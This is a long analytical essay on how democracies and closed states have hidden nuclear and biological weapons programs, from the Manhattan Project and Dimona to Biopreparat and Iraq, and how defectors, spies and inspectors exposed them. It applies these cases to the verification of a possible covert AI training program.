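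Parliament did not notice the Chevaline project before Defence Secretary Francis Pym revealed it on 24 January 1980, in what he described as the first Commons debate on nuclear weapons policy for 15 years (Hansard, 1980). He put the cost at about £1,000 million and said that development was close to completion. According to Sheldon, the project had started in 1972 with an expected cost of £175 million. Even after inflation, the cost had tripled. Stoddart and Baylis (2003) found in *Britain and the Chevaline Project* that four governments had kept the project secret from many of their own Cabinet members.

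Members of Parliament had nevertheless voted for the money every year. When a peer asked in May 1980 where it had come from, the government named only a broad heading, Vote 2 of the defense estimates. It refused to give annual figures because they might reveal the timing and scope of the work (Hansard). Spread over the ten years to 1982, the cost averages about £100 million a year, or very roughly 1 to 2 percent of British defense spending. A member reading the estimates could not have spotted an amount that small without knowing what to look for. British ministers had hidden weapons spending from Parliament before. A British Academy chronology records that officials briefed Winston Churchill in December 1951 on how the previous governments had concealed the cost of the atomic bomb.

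Some information about Chevaline had already escaped, since American officials knew of it from Britain's use of their test facilities and Pym complained of mistaken public reports. But Pym chose when to confirm the project and how much to reveal. The upgraded missiles entered service in the summer of 1982 (Hansard (1983)), so the Soviet government had more than two years' official notice. That notice came from Pym's announcement, not from a parliamentary inquiry.

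Sheldon's committee published a critical report, and the defense ministry began to send it information on projects costing more than £100 million. A 1982 agreement provided for reports to the committee on secret projects costing more than £250 million. But in 1987 a minister confirmed that the ministry had left the Zircon spy satellite out of its list of major projects on national security grounds, though it had informed the auditors (Hansard (1987)).

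Britain spent £12 billion on its nuclear forces in 2025/26, according to Allison (2026) in *New UK Commons committee to scrutinise nuclear spending places much public money*. In 2026 the Public Accounts Committee was still dissatisfied with the published information on many of these programs, which it called "too vague" for Parliament to challenge, as West reported in *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*. In June the government agreed to seek a new Commons committee to examine nuclear spending (Defence Nuclear Enterprise, 2026), and in September it was still working to set one up. The Public Accounts Committee had asked for the House of Commons to appoint the members, but under the government's plan the prime minister will appoint them. A Parliament that cannot trace spending on weapons Britain admits to having would have trouble finding an undeclared project among them.

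### Punishment after the fact

The political scientist Michael Colaresi thinks late disclosure can still do much good. *Democracy Declassified* (2014), his book on secrecy and oversight, begins with what he calls the secrecy dilemma. A democracy needs to hide some things from its rivals, but once leaders can decide what to hide, citizens cannot tell whether a secret protects the country or covers up corruption and incompetence.

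Colaresi's answer is to let the legislature open the files and question those responsible once a secret has lost its military value. The government can then keep the secret for as long as it needs to, but a leader who is tempted to abuse secrecy has to expect exposure later. His examples include Watergate, which forced Nixon to resign, and the Iran-Contra affair, in which Ronald Reagan's officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Reagan stayed in office, but his approval rating fell and he lost some of his ability to get laws passed. Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* applies the argument to the Senate's report on the CIA's torture of prisoners and suggests that the report might restrain future presidents, at least in the short term. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, believed a future president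 could still bring the methods back.

The threat is weaker if the leader expects to be gone when the secret comes out. By the time Pym announced Chevaline, Edward Heath, Harold Wilson and James Callaghan had all left Downing Street. Investigators also need records, and Sidney Gottlieb, who headed the CIA division that included Gordon's branch, destroyed a set of its files before he retired. Legislators also have to want to know. Hernes, who once led the Norwegian parliament's oversight committee, wrote in a review of Colaresi's book that politicians and citizens across democracies show little interest in covert operations. Some violations might not disgrace anyone, because voters who thought the other side was cheating might admire a president who had secretly kept pace with it.

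If the threat of exposure works, it makes a democracy less likely to break an agreement, but it does not help a rival detect a violation in time. Suppose a president is considering a secret program that would produce results after four years, and expects Congress to expose it after six. Fear of disgrace may persuade the president not to start. If it doesn't, the rival learns the truth two years too late. The rival also cannot tell how much the president fears disgrace, so a government in Moscow or Beijing would have little reason to rely on Congress instead of its own intelligence.

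## Secret from the public, secret from a rival

Premise 3 is that whatever gets out of an open state reaches its rival. That is true of anything a newspaper prints, but a rival can also learn things the public never hears. Three democracies built nuclear weapons in secret, and in two cases a foreign government knew long before the voters did. Soviet intelligence learned of the American atomic bomb project about four years before Hiroshima. Nearly two decades before an Israeli technician described his country's program to a newspaper, American officials had concluded that Israel had the bomb. India's tests in 1974 and 1998 surprised both its public and the CIA.

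### The Manhattan Project

In February 1945 the project to build the first atomic bombs employed 120,000 people and had spent $1.2 billion, according to Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). Turnover was so high that perhaps half a million people worked on the project at some point. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* estimates the cost up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 prices. The whole war cost the United States about $3.3 trillion, so the bomb accounted for around 0.6 percent of the total.

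Very few of the 120,000 knew what they were making. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that each person know only what the job required. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, describes how the army split up factory blueprints so that nobody saw too much of the design, and how plant managers spread their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at one uranium plant received a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Some scientists hated the system, and Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by 18 months. But it meant that most employees could have told a reporter only that something large and strange was going on.

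On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every editor and broadcaster in the country not to mention atomic energy, uranium, plutonium and a list of related subjects. Compliance was voluntary. Groves feared the request would do more harm than good. Thousands of journalists could infer from the list which subjects mattered. The censors also advised against complete silence around the plants in Tennessee and Washington State. The army had taken people's land there and some of them had gone to court, so a local newspaper that ignored the story would have looked odd.

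Editors mostly complied, with some lapses. In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist reported that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. At about the same time, Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft board as saying that a local plant was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The censors got both stories withdrawn before they spread far.

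The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, considers the worst breach to be a newspaper article from March 1944. After a vacation in New Mexico, the Cleveland Press columnist John Raper wrote about a guarded "mystery city" called Los Alamos, run by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, where people had reportedly heard tremendous explosions. Raper did not know what the place was for, but he repeated local rumors of chemical weapons, new explosives and a ray that stopped aircraft engines. Groves considered having him drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties. The censors stopped Time magazine from printing a related story.

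Careless talk was far more common than bad journalism. Counterintelligence agents handled over 1,500 cases of project information reaching people who should not have had it, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the project's official history. In some of these cases, Southern clergymen had preached that the power of God was greater than the energy in uranium 235. Agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. The official history attributed secrecy mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front, and less to the threat of prosecution.

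### Getting the money past Congress

At first the project used money that Congress had approved for the Army Corps of Engineers and under the vague heading "Expediting Production". By early 1944 its leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the coming year and decided they had to tell some members of Congress. On 18 February Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, the government's senior science administrator, briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives. In June Stimson and Bush briefed four senators. The seven legislators, who came from both parties, promised to get the money approved without any discussion of its purpose.

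The legislators kept the promise, with one apparent exception. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson says she read the floor debates on the 1944 bill, which contained $800 million for the bomb, and found nobody who had questioned the item. One legislator apparently told a journalist. By his own account, Speaker Sam Rayburn took the journalist aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the journalist didn't.

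A few other members of Congress were harder to put off. Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime waste decided to visit the plutonium works in Washington State, but the War Department refused to allow it. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who liked to inspect military sites at his own expense, wanted to see the Tennessee plants in late 1943, but Patterson talked him out of it. In February 1945 Engel threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know what the project was. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough list of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Stimson and another Republican persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor by promising him a visit. Engel and four colleagues toured the Tennessee site in May, two months before the first test, and came away ready to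 vote for more money.

People on Capitol Hill told Edmondson that nobody could keep such a secret there now, because members would rush to tell the press. She is less sure, because only a few senior members would hear about such a program, and in her experience senior members of the national security committees tend to be discreet. The current rules for the most secret military programs, which limit the details to about a dozen legislators, would legally permit a similar arrangement.

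### What Moscow knew

In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, the historian says the first report of an atomic bomb project probably reached Moscow from London. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy, was private secretary to the minister who oversaw Britain's atomic research, and he passed on reports the minister received. In late 1941 a communist doctor told Soviet intelligence officers in New York that, according to a physicist friend, American scientists were going to London to discuss an enormously powerful explosive. A few months later Moscow made the bomb a leading priority for its New York station. The secrecy itself was also a clue, because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and in April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin about the gap in the journals.

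For a while Soviet recruiters had little success in the United States. Counterintelligence agents caught several of their contacts at Berkeley and Chicago. The agents rarely prosecuted, preferring to remove suspects from secret work. The army, for example, called up the chemist Clarence Hiskey and posted him to northern Canada. The Soviets had more success in 1944. Klaus Fuchs, who had come over with a British delegation late in 1943, began meeting a Soviet courier in February. That fall Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, went to considerable trouble to find a Soviet intelligence officer and volunteer. The engineer Russell McNutt supplied plans of the uranium plant.

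*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that these spies made up less than 0.1 percent of the project's employees and passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately delivered the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured Soviet scientists that the FBI had not planted it. The Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949. The historian David Holloway thinks it would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 even without spies.

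Stalin therefore knew of the project three years before Truman did, according to the Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note*. Truman, whose committee had failed to get through the gate, learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. American officials were still unaware of the extent of the spying in 1944, when an official history stated that prompt investigation had kept any substantial information from foreign spies (Aftergood 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). Until 1995 the public knew of only two spies at Los Alamos (Klehr and Haynes 2019, *Project SOLO and the Seborers*). The name of a fourth, the army technician Oscar Seborer, came out in 2019 (Gibson 2025, *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*).

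The German government could read the same American newspapers, including the Cleveland Press, but it seems to have learned almost nothing about the project. American investigators found no German espionage against it. Unlike Germany, the Soviet Union had sympathizers among British and American scientists. American openness helped Soviet espionage to some extent, since the Communist Party was legal and Soviet diplomats could move around and meet people. The alliance also helped, because Soviet officials were in the country to manage wartime aid. So did the hurry to finish, which led Groves to employ people his security officers distrusted. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that Groves worried more about Congress than about Soviet spies. The Soviet Union learned very little through the press and the legislature, the institutions most central to the usual argument about democracies.

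### Dimona

Israel began building a reactor near the desert town of Dimona in the late 1950s, with French help under a secret agreement. American U-2 spy planes had photographed the site by 1958, but US intelligence did not recognize it as a reactor suited to making plutonium until late 1960. Israeli officials had called it a textile plant and, another time, a metallurgical laboratory. Henry Gomberg, an American nuclear engineer who had visited Israel, provided one useful tip. British and American newspapers reported the story in December 1960, and Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion then told parliament that the reactor was for peaceful research. An official American review concluded that the agencies had had enough information to work out the truth earlier.

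Under pressure from Washington, Israel let American scientists visit Dimona about once a year for most of the 1960s. They were guests rather than inspectors, and the Israelis decided what they saw. The scientists never found the underground plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. The journalist Seymour Hersh later reported that the Israelis had built a false control room and bricked up the elevators. After some of these visits, American diplomats assured Egypt, Israel's main enemy, that they had found no sign of a weapons program.

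Historians generally believe that Israel assembled its first crude bombs just before the war of June 1967. By 1968 the CIA had concluded that Israel had nuclear weapons. A senior CIA official later said that President Johnson responded by ordering the agency's director to tell nobody else. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding that Israel would neither test nor declare its weapons and the United States would stop pressing. The visits ended. The American government kept quiet more to avoid a public quarrel with a friend than to protect its sources.

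Whether this counts as timely detection depends on what the detecting government needed to know. The United States recognized the reactor more than six years before the bomb, which left plenty of time to act, but it reached a firm conclusion about the weapons roughly a year too late.

Military censorship prevented Israeli newspapers from reporting on the country's nuclear weapons from their own sources. They could quote foreign publications, so an attentive reader knew roughly what was going on by the 1970s, but nobody with inside knowledge had confirmed it in public. Mordechai Vanunu did so in 1986. He had worked as a technician at Dimona for about nine years, partly in the underground plant, and he gave the Sunday Times in London some 60 photographs he had secretly taken there. Experts the newspaper consulted estimated that Israel had made enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons, several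 times most earlier estimates.

By the time the article appeared on 5 October, Vanunu had disappeared. A woman working for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had lured him to Rome, where other agents drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. A court tried him behind closed doors and sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage. He spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, the authorities have barred him from leaving the country and limited his contact with foreigners.

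According to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a human source is the surest way to find a hidden stock of weapons, since a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them. Vanunu's evidence was better than anything the American visitors had brought back. But he spoke more than 25 years after construction began, and his punishment must have discouraged anyone at Dimona who was thinking of doing the same.

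### India's two surprises

India tested its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974. About 75 scientists and engineers had worked on it. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi discussed the decision with a handful of advisers and scientists, and her defense minister reportedly heard about the test only afterward. American intelligence agencies knew that India could build a bomb but had no warning of the test. A review that summer blamed the low priority the agencies had given India and poor communication between them.

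American satellites did better in December 1995, when they picked up preparations for another test at the same site, Pokhran in the Rajasthan desert. The US ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, the New York Times published the story, and the test did not take place. But the Indians also learned from the episode what the satellites could see.

In the spring of 1998, army engineers at Pokhran worked mostly at night and returned their vehicles to the same places before dawn. They covered cables with sand and vegetation and shaped the excavated sand to look windblown. Scientists traveled under false names and wore army uniforms at the site. India set off three devices on 11 May. A satellite had photographed some of the final preparations a few hours earlier, but no analyst looked at the pictures in time.

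The concealment was skillful, but India's open political system had revealed the intention, and American intelligence, the main foreign service watching India, did not take it seriously. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which had come to power in March, had said in its manifesto that it would consider adding nuclear weapons to India's arsenal. A review led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah found that American officials had assumed the new government would see its interests as they did.

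The 1998 case is weak evidence that a democracy can hide a large program, because the world had known for 24 years that India could make a nuclear explosive, and preparing a few shafts takes far less time and labor than building a reactor. The case is better evidence that a government can learn to evade satellites once it knows what exposed its earlier preparations.

### Why so few insiders talked

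All three countries faced war or feared destruction. The United States thought it was racing Hitler to the bomb. Israel's founders remembered the Holocaust and had hostile states on every border. India had lost a war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. Most people who knew about the programs, including opposition politicians, thought their country needed the weapon. India also let very few people know, while the American and Israeli governments had censors to limit the damage if someone talked. But these are the secret programs that lasted long enough to produce a bomb, so they probably make secrecy look easier for democracies than it is.

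A skeptic could also object, with some force, that none of the three governments was violating a treaty it had joined. No treaty banned the American bomb, and neither Israel nor India ever signed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Insiders with doubts could call the work unwise or immoral, but not a breach of an agreement their government had asked others to keep. The 2001 press report on American biodefense research followed a long argument among officials about whether the work was legal, and a plain violation would presumably cause a fiercer argument.

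Still, both Israel and India had broken lesser promises. Israel had assured Norway, which sold it heavy water for the reactor, that the use would be peaceful. India had given Canada the same assurance about the reactor that made the plutonium for its 1974 test, and got around it by calling the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". No insider seems to have gone to a newspaper over either broken promise.

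Moral objections did not produce public leaks in the United States either. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, and kept his reasons to himself until long after the war. In July 1945 about 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused published surrender terms, and they sent it to the president through official channels. Hall, by contrast, told Soviet intelligence that he was talking to protect the Soviet Union from blackmail at a future peace conference.

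A treaty would probably give more people a motive like Hall's, because a rival that was keeping its side of a bargain would have a better claim to the truth than Stalin had. It might also let them tell an inspector instead of becoming spies. A treaty that the newspapers had debated for months would matter more to an ordinary engineer than an obscure promise to Norway. But some insiders would conclude that the other side was cheating too, and they might feel no more guilt than the staff at Dimona did. Because these three cases involved no treaty, they somewhat overstate a would-be violator's chances of keeping the secret, by an amount that nobody can estimate from them.

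### Conditions for a covert AI program

An American government that trained AI in breach of an agreement could appeal to fear of China, but it would be asking for silence in peacetime, without an Office of Censorship. It would also find its workforce harder to control. By one measure, nearly half of the world's leading AI researchers come from China, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), so background checks might be impossible to complete for many of the people the project wanted. Engineers told to move to an isolated site could join a startup instead. Excluding people because of where they were born is also risky. The United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in the 1950s on unproven suspicions, and he went on to build missiles for China.

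Compartmentalization would work for part of the staff. A technician replacing chips does not need to know which model the chips are training. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research institute RAND, told AI Frontiers that only small groups need direct access to a leading model's weights, the numbers that training produces. But the people who design the training would understand their work far better than most workers on the bomb understood theirs, and they would know whether the agreement allowed it.

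Spies could also gain more from a covert AI program than they did from the Manhattan Project. Fuchs and Hall could hand over designs, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, and it did not test a bomb until four years after the United States. Someone with unrestricted access to a model's weights can copy the finished product, so one recruit could give a rival both proof of the violation and the model itself. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that nationalism, money and a belief in open software will motivate spies as communism did in the 1940s. Since Chinese intelligence already targets American AI developers, an American president might hide a covert training program from voters for several years and still fail to hide it from Beijing.

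## How closed states hide programs, and how they are found out

Premise 4 is that closed states have no equivalent of the press, legislature and legal protections that can expose a secret in a democracy. This was almost literally true of the Soviet Union. Smithson notes in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that Soviet scientists who objected to making germ weapons could not turn to the press or the legislature, because censors read everything before publication and the parliament approved whatever the Communist Party proposed. Foreign governments still learned of the Soviet program, and of secret weapons work in Iraq, Taiwan, Iran, Libya and Syria, from defectors, exiles, suppliers and spies. In the Soviet case, they waited well over a decade for proof.

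### Keeping insiders quiet

The Soviet Union put much of its secret weapons work in closed cities, which mapmakers omitted and outsiders needed a permit to enter. Sarov, where scientists designed the Soviet atomic bomb, went by the postal name Arzamas-16. Institutes in the germ-weapons program used post office box numbers as addresses. According to a University of Maryland (2013) slide presentation, each institute had two KGB departments, which controlled its security, records and communications.

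Exit controls were just as important. Soviet citizens needed the state's permission to go abroad, and only a handful of the most trusted germ-weapons scientists ever got it. Fleeing abroad was treason, punishable by death. A 1934 law had provided for exiling a fleeing soldier's relatives to Siberia even if they had known nothing of his plans. Stalin's successors dropped that rule, but a scientist who defected alone still left his family within reach of the KGB. In 1991, Rihab Taha, who led Iraq's germ-weapons research, made her scientists sign a document accepting execution if they revealed the work.

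Leading Soviet weapons scientists were also rewarded with good pay, special vacations and access to shops closed to other citizens, and they stood to lose all of it by talking.

The germ-weapons program also had cover stories for its own staff, which officials called legends. The "open legend" was that an institute did civilian research, and about 15 percent of the work really was civilian. Employees with more access were told the "closed legend", that the institute was developing defenses against germ weapons. Only people with a further clearance officially learned that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance.

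Many others guessed the program's purpose. New scientists found it odd that managers told them not to talk to colleagues in neighboring laboratories, and they could see the guards around nearby buildings. One scientist vomited within minutes of learning what the research was for. Igor Domaradskij, a senior figure in the program, remarked that only someone very inexperienced could have failed to understand it. But people who had only guessed would have had little evidence to give a foreign government.

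A treaty gives insiders a reason to speak only if they know what it forbids. The Soviet newspaper Pravda reported that the ban on biological weapons had come into force but did not print the articles setting out the prohibition. Civilian scientists in the program later said that nobody had told them about the treaty. Scientists at the military institutes knew about it, but their superiors told them that the United States was cheating, a claim for which the KGB never gave them any evidence.

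### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the program was stagnating. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, credits its revival mainly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with friends in the Kremlin, and Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the program. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and he could get it most easily by promising weapons.

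In 1971, while its diplomats were negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its biological weapons program, based on genetic engineering. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) reports that the American and Soviet negotiators deleted a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from Britain's draft. Moscow signed the treaty in April 1972. The following year a secret decree set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that made medical and veterinary products and carried out much of the new weapons research. When the treaty took effect in March 1975, the Soviet government declared that it had no biological weapons.

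Smithson puts the whole Soviet germ program at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 people, roughly 30,000 of them in Biopreparat. The Manhattan Project employed not quite twice as many at its peak. One Soviet plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had ten fermenters, each four stories high, and could have made 300 metric tons of anthrax in ten months. Such figures measure capacity rather than output, and the CIA thought that Ken Alibek, the program's best-known defector, exaggerated how much the program produced. Iraq's germ program needed only about 500 people. The Soviet one was so large that, by the reasoning of premise 1, somebody should have exposed it early.

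Before the treaty, Western intelligence had many suspicions about the Soviet germ-weapons program but could prove very little. In 1957 aerial photographs of Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea showed towers and military buildings. The island was the program's main open-air test site, but a 1965 American report did not identify it as a germ-weapons test site, partly because its layout did not resemble American ones and it lacked a sophisticated airstrip. In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union had some ability to retaliate with germ weapons but would probably not use them first. Photographs could not show whether a site made vaccines or weapons, because the fermenters and laboratories for both look much the same from above.

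Soviet spies also had trouble finding out what the United States was doing. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to falsely tell Moscow that the American program had secretly continued. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in 1971, and it ended that year. Leitenberg doubts that it influenced the Soviet decision and notes that Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American program.

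### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, maintenance workers at Compound 19, a military plant in Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a vent filter. Anthrax spores drifted over the southern part of the city, and at least 68 people died. About ten days later, a local health official told doctors that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. The authorities moved the sick to a military hospital, vaccinated residents, kept mourners away from funerals and laid new asphalt over parts of the compound.

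The first report of the outbreak in the West appeared in October, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet émigrés. That month the CIA considered a weapons accident possible but lacked the evidence to say so. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the American documents that followed the newspaper report. After further émigré reports, analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted communications from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and of a visit by the Soviet defense minister. The agencies had held this material for months without seeing its importance, until human sources, including a physician who had spoken to doctors treating the victims, told them what to look for.

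By March 1980 American intelligence had a fairly accurate account of the outbreak. The State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* records a "high probability" that the plant still had an active germ-weapons program. The State Department itself dissented, accepting that the accident had involved germ-weapons stocks but not that the evidence proved current production.

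Washington could get no further for the rest of the decade. Anthrax was common in the region's livestock, so the story about meat was plausible. The treaty allowed defensive research, and nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how much anthrax had escaped. The treaty let states complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Moscow also would not let foreign investigators into the city.

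American accusations had also lost some credibility. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration charged that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, but scientists found the evidence unconvincing. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, had been asked by the CIA to review the Sverdlovsk reports. He doubted the agency's second-hand sources, and an American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time told him nothing that suggested anything unusual. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present the meat story in the United States and called it plausible.

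American intelligence continued to accuse Moscow. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency published *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a booklet that said the Soviet Union was bringing new biotechnology into an offensive program. The claim was correct, but Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, later said that the estimates of those years had little credibility because they too often went beyond the evidence. In one declassified assessment of new Soviet agents, the CIA conceded that its data did not "incontrovertibly tie" the agents to the tests it had observed.

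Meselson reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples from the KGB for 13 years, and the samples showed that victims had inhaled the spores. Scientific proof came 15 years after the accident, when Meselson and colleagues (1994) reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

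### Pasechnik, Alibek and the admission

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris during a visit to France. British intelligence flew him to England and questioned him at length. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he revealed a program ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. His account also overturned a common belief in both governments that states with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

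Evidence strong enough to act on emerged about fourteen and a half years after the treaty came into force. Leitenberg says that by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 germ-weapons agents and the means of delivering them. The stockpile still consisted of older strains, so Pasechnik may have spoken before the genetically modified ones went into large-scale production, but he was far too late to stop the Soviet Union from acquiring an arsenal.

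The public knew nothing of this for some time because Washington and London wanted to settle the matter quietly and were reluctant to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, who was losing control of his country. Their ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. The Spectator (1993) seems to have been the first British publication to name Pasechnik, more than three years after he defected.

*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published Kremlin papers from these months. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry had proposed exchanging some information on biological weapons with the Americans. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict everything Moscow had said, and the ministry backed down. After the May protest, Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy director, brought the Foreign Ministry a draft reply. According to the University of Maryland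 slides, Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov told Alibek he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

Officials misled each other too. On 15 May the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent Gorbachev a letter that gave a very selective account of the program. But Leitenberg is certain from Politburo documents that Gorbachev knew an illegal program existed. American and British leaders and diplomats raised it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, and he repeatedly denied it.

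Western experts began visiting Soviet sites in January 1991. Staff had memorized cover stories and hidden what they could move, but they could not hide the explosive test chambers, and the visitors left more suspicious. The violation continued. Its discovery had given the American and British governments the evidence they lacked in 1980, but they were unwilling to press hard enough to end it.

Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him. In early 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were right. That September a Russian deputy foreign minister acknowledged that the offensive program had run until March 1992, in violation of the treaty.

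When Alibek defected that fall, Russia had already admitted the outline of the story. He confirmed it and added a great deal about production, war plans and genetically altered germs. But defectors are of limited use to people who don't know what to ask. One American scientist who questioned Alibek dismissed his account of the altered germs as "sheer fantasy". Serguei Popov, who had worked on such germs, said that American intelligence officials did not debrief him until eight years after he arrived in the United States.

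Much about the Soviet biological weapons program is still hidden. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the program was purely defensive. Zilinskas notes that none of the military officers who ran it has spoken about it except to deny it, and most of the public evidence comes from Biopreparat's civilians. Russia has never let outsiders into its three main military laboratories.

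### Two more defectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and set up a commission of inspectors, UNSCOM. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run the weapons programs and then their concealment. In August 1995 he fled to Jordan, and two weeks later he talked to UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, for about three hours, according to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*.

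By then Baghdad had already reacted to his departure. Officials expected him to talk, so they blamed him for the concealment and led inspectors to crates of documents on a chicken farm. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq withdrew its latest declaration on biological weapons and admitted that it had put germs into bombs and missiles. Iraq also disclosed a plan to make an atomic bomb quickly from nuclear material that was under international inspection. Even then it withheld information. According to PBS, the biological papers on the farm described research but not how Iraq had turned germs into weapons.

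Before Kamel defected, inspectors had learned that Iraq imported about 39 tons of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. When Iraq could not account for much of it, it admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had produced germ agents. Kamel's defection five weeks later forced Iraq to disclose most of the rest. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq Is Still a Threat, U.N. Says* attributes the revelations entirely to the defection, which is a little unfair to the inspectors.

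The evidence of Iraq's biological weapons came too late for anyone who needed it before the 1991 Gulf War. In January 1991 Iraq had 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with germ agents and toxins. American and allied aircraft did not bomb the places where these were hidden or the main factory, Al Hakam, which intelligence had not identified. Hussein Kamel, a defector who had run Iraq's weapons programs, later told the chief UN weapons inspector, Rolf Ekéus, that Iraq had since destroyed the weapons.

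Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the institute that housed Taiwan's secret nuclear weapons work, had been a CIA informant for several years. Taiwan was a party-based autocracy that had lifted martial law only in 1987. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and under American pressure in the 1970s it had promised to stop work that could lead to a bomb. In January 1988 the CIA helped Chang and his family leave for the United States. American officials then confronted Taiwan's government, which shut down its largest research reactor and ended the program before it had built a weapon.

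Chang spied for the United States long before he defected, so Washington could follow Taiwan's program while it was under way. Washington also had unusual power over Taiwan, which depended on the United States for its defense and for nuclear fuel. Similar evidence of a Chinese program would not have ended it so easily.

### Exiles, suppliers and foreign agents

Exile groups can publish information that people at home cannot. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the political wing of an armed opposition group, revealed a secret nuclear site near Natanz at a press conference in Washington. The group wrongly described the site as a plant for making reactor fuel. Independent analysts used satellite pictures to work out that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant, and international inspectors confirmed this on a visit in February 2003. Iran did not begin enriching uranium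 there until 2006.

The exile group that revealed Natanz may not have found the site by itself. American intelligence was probably already watching it, and some journalists have reported that a foreign service passed the information to the exiles. Exiles also want to bring down the government they accuse, and some of this group's later claims turned out to be wrong. But its report named a place that others could check, so its motives mattered less.

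Libya's purchases abroad exposed its nuclear program, because Muammar Gaddafi could intimidate scientists at home but not a supplier's employees in Malaysia, Dubai or Switzerland. From 1997 Libya bought uranium enrichment equipment from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. American and British intelligence had recruited an informant inside the network. In October 2003 they arranged for a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to be diverted to Italy while it was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Gaddafi's government had already begun secret talks about its weapons, and in December it announced that it would give them up. Inspectors found many of the parts still in their boxes.

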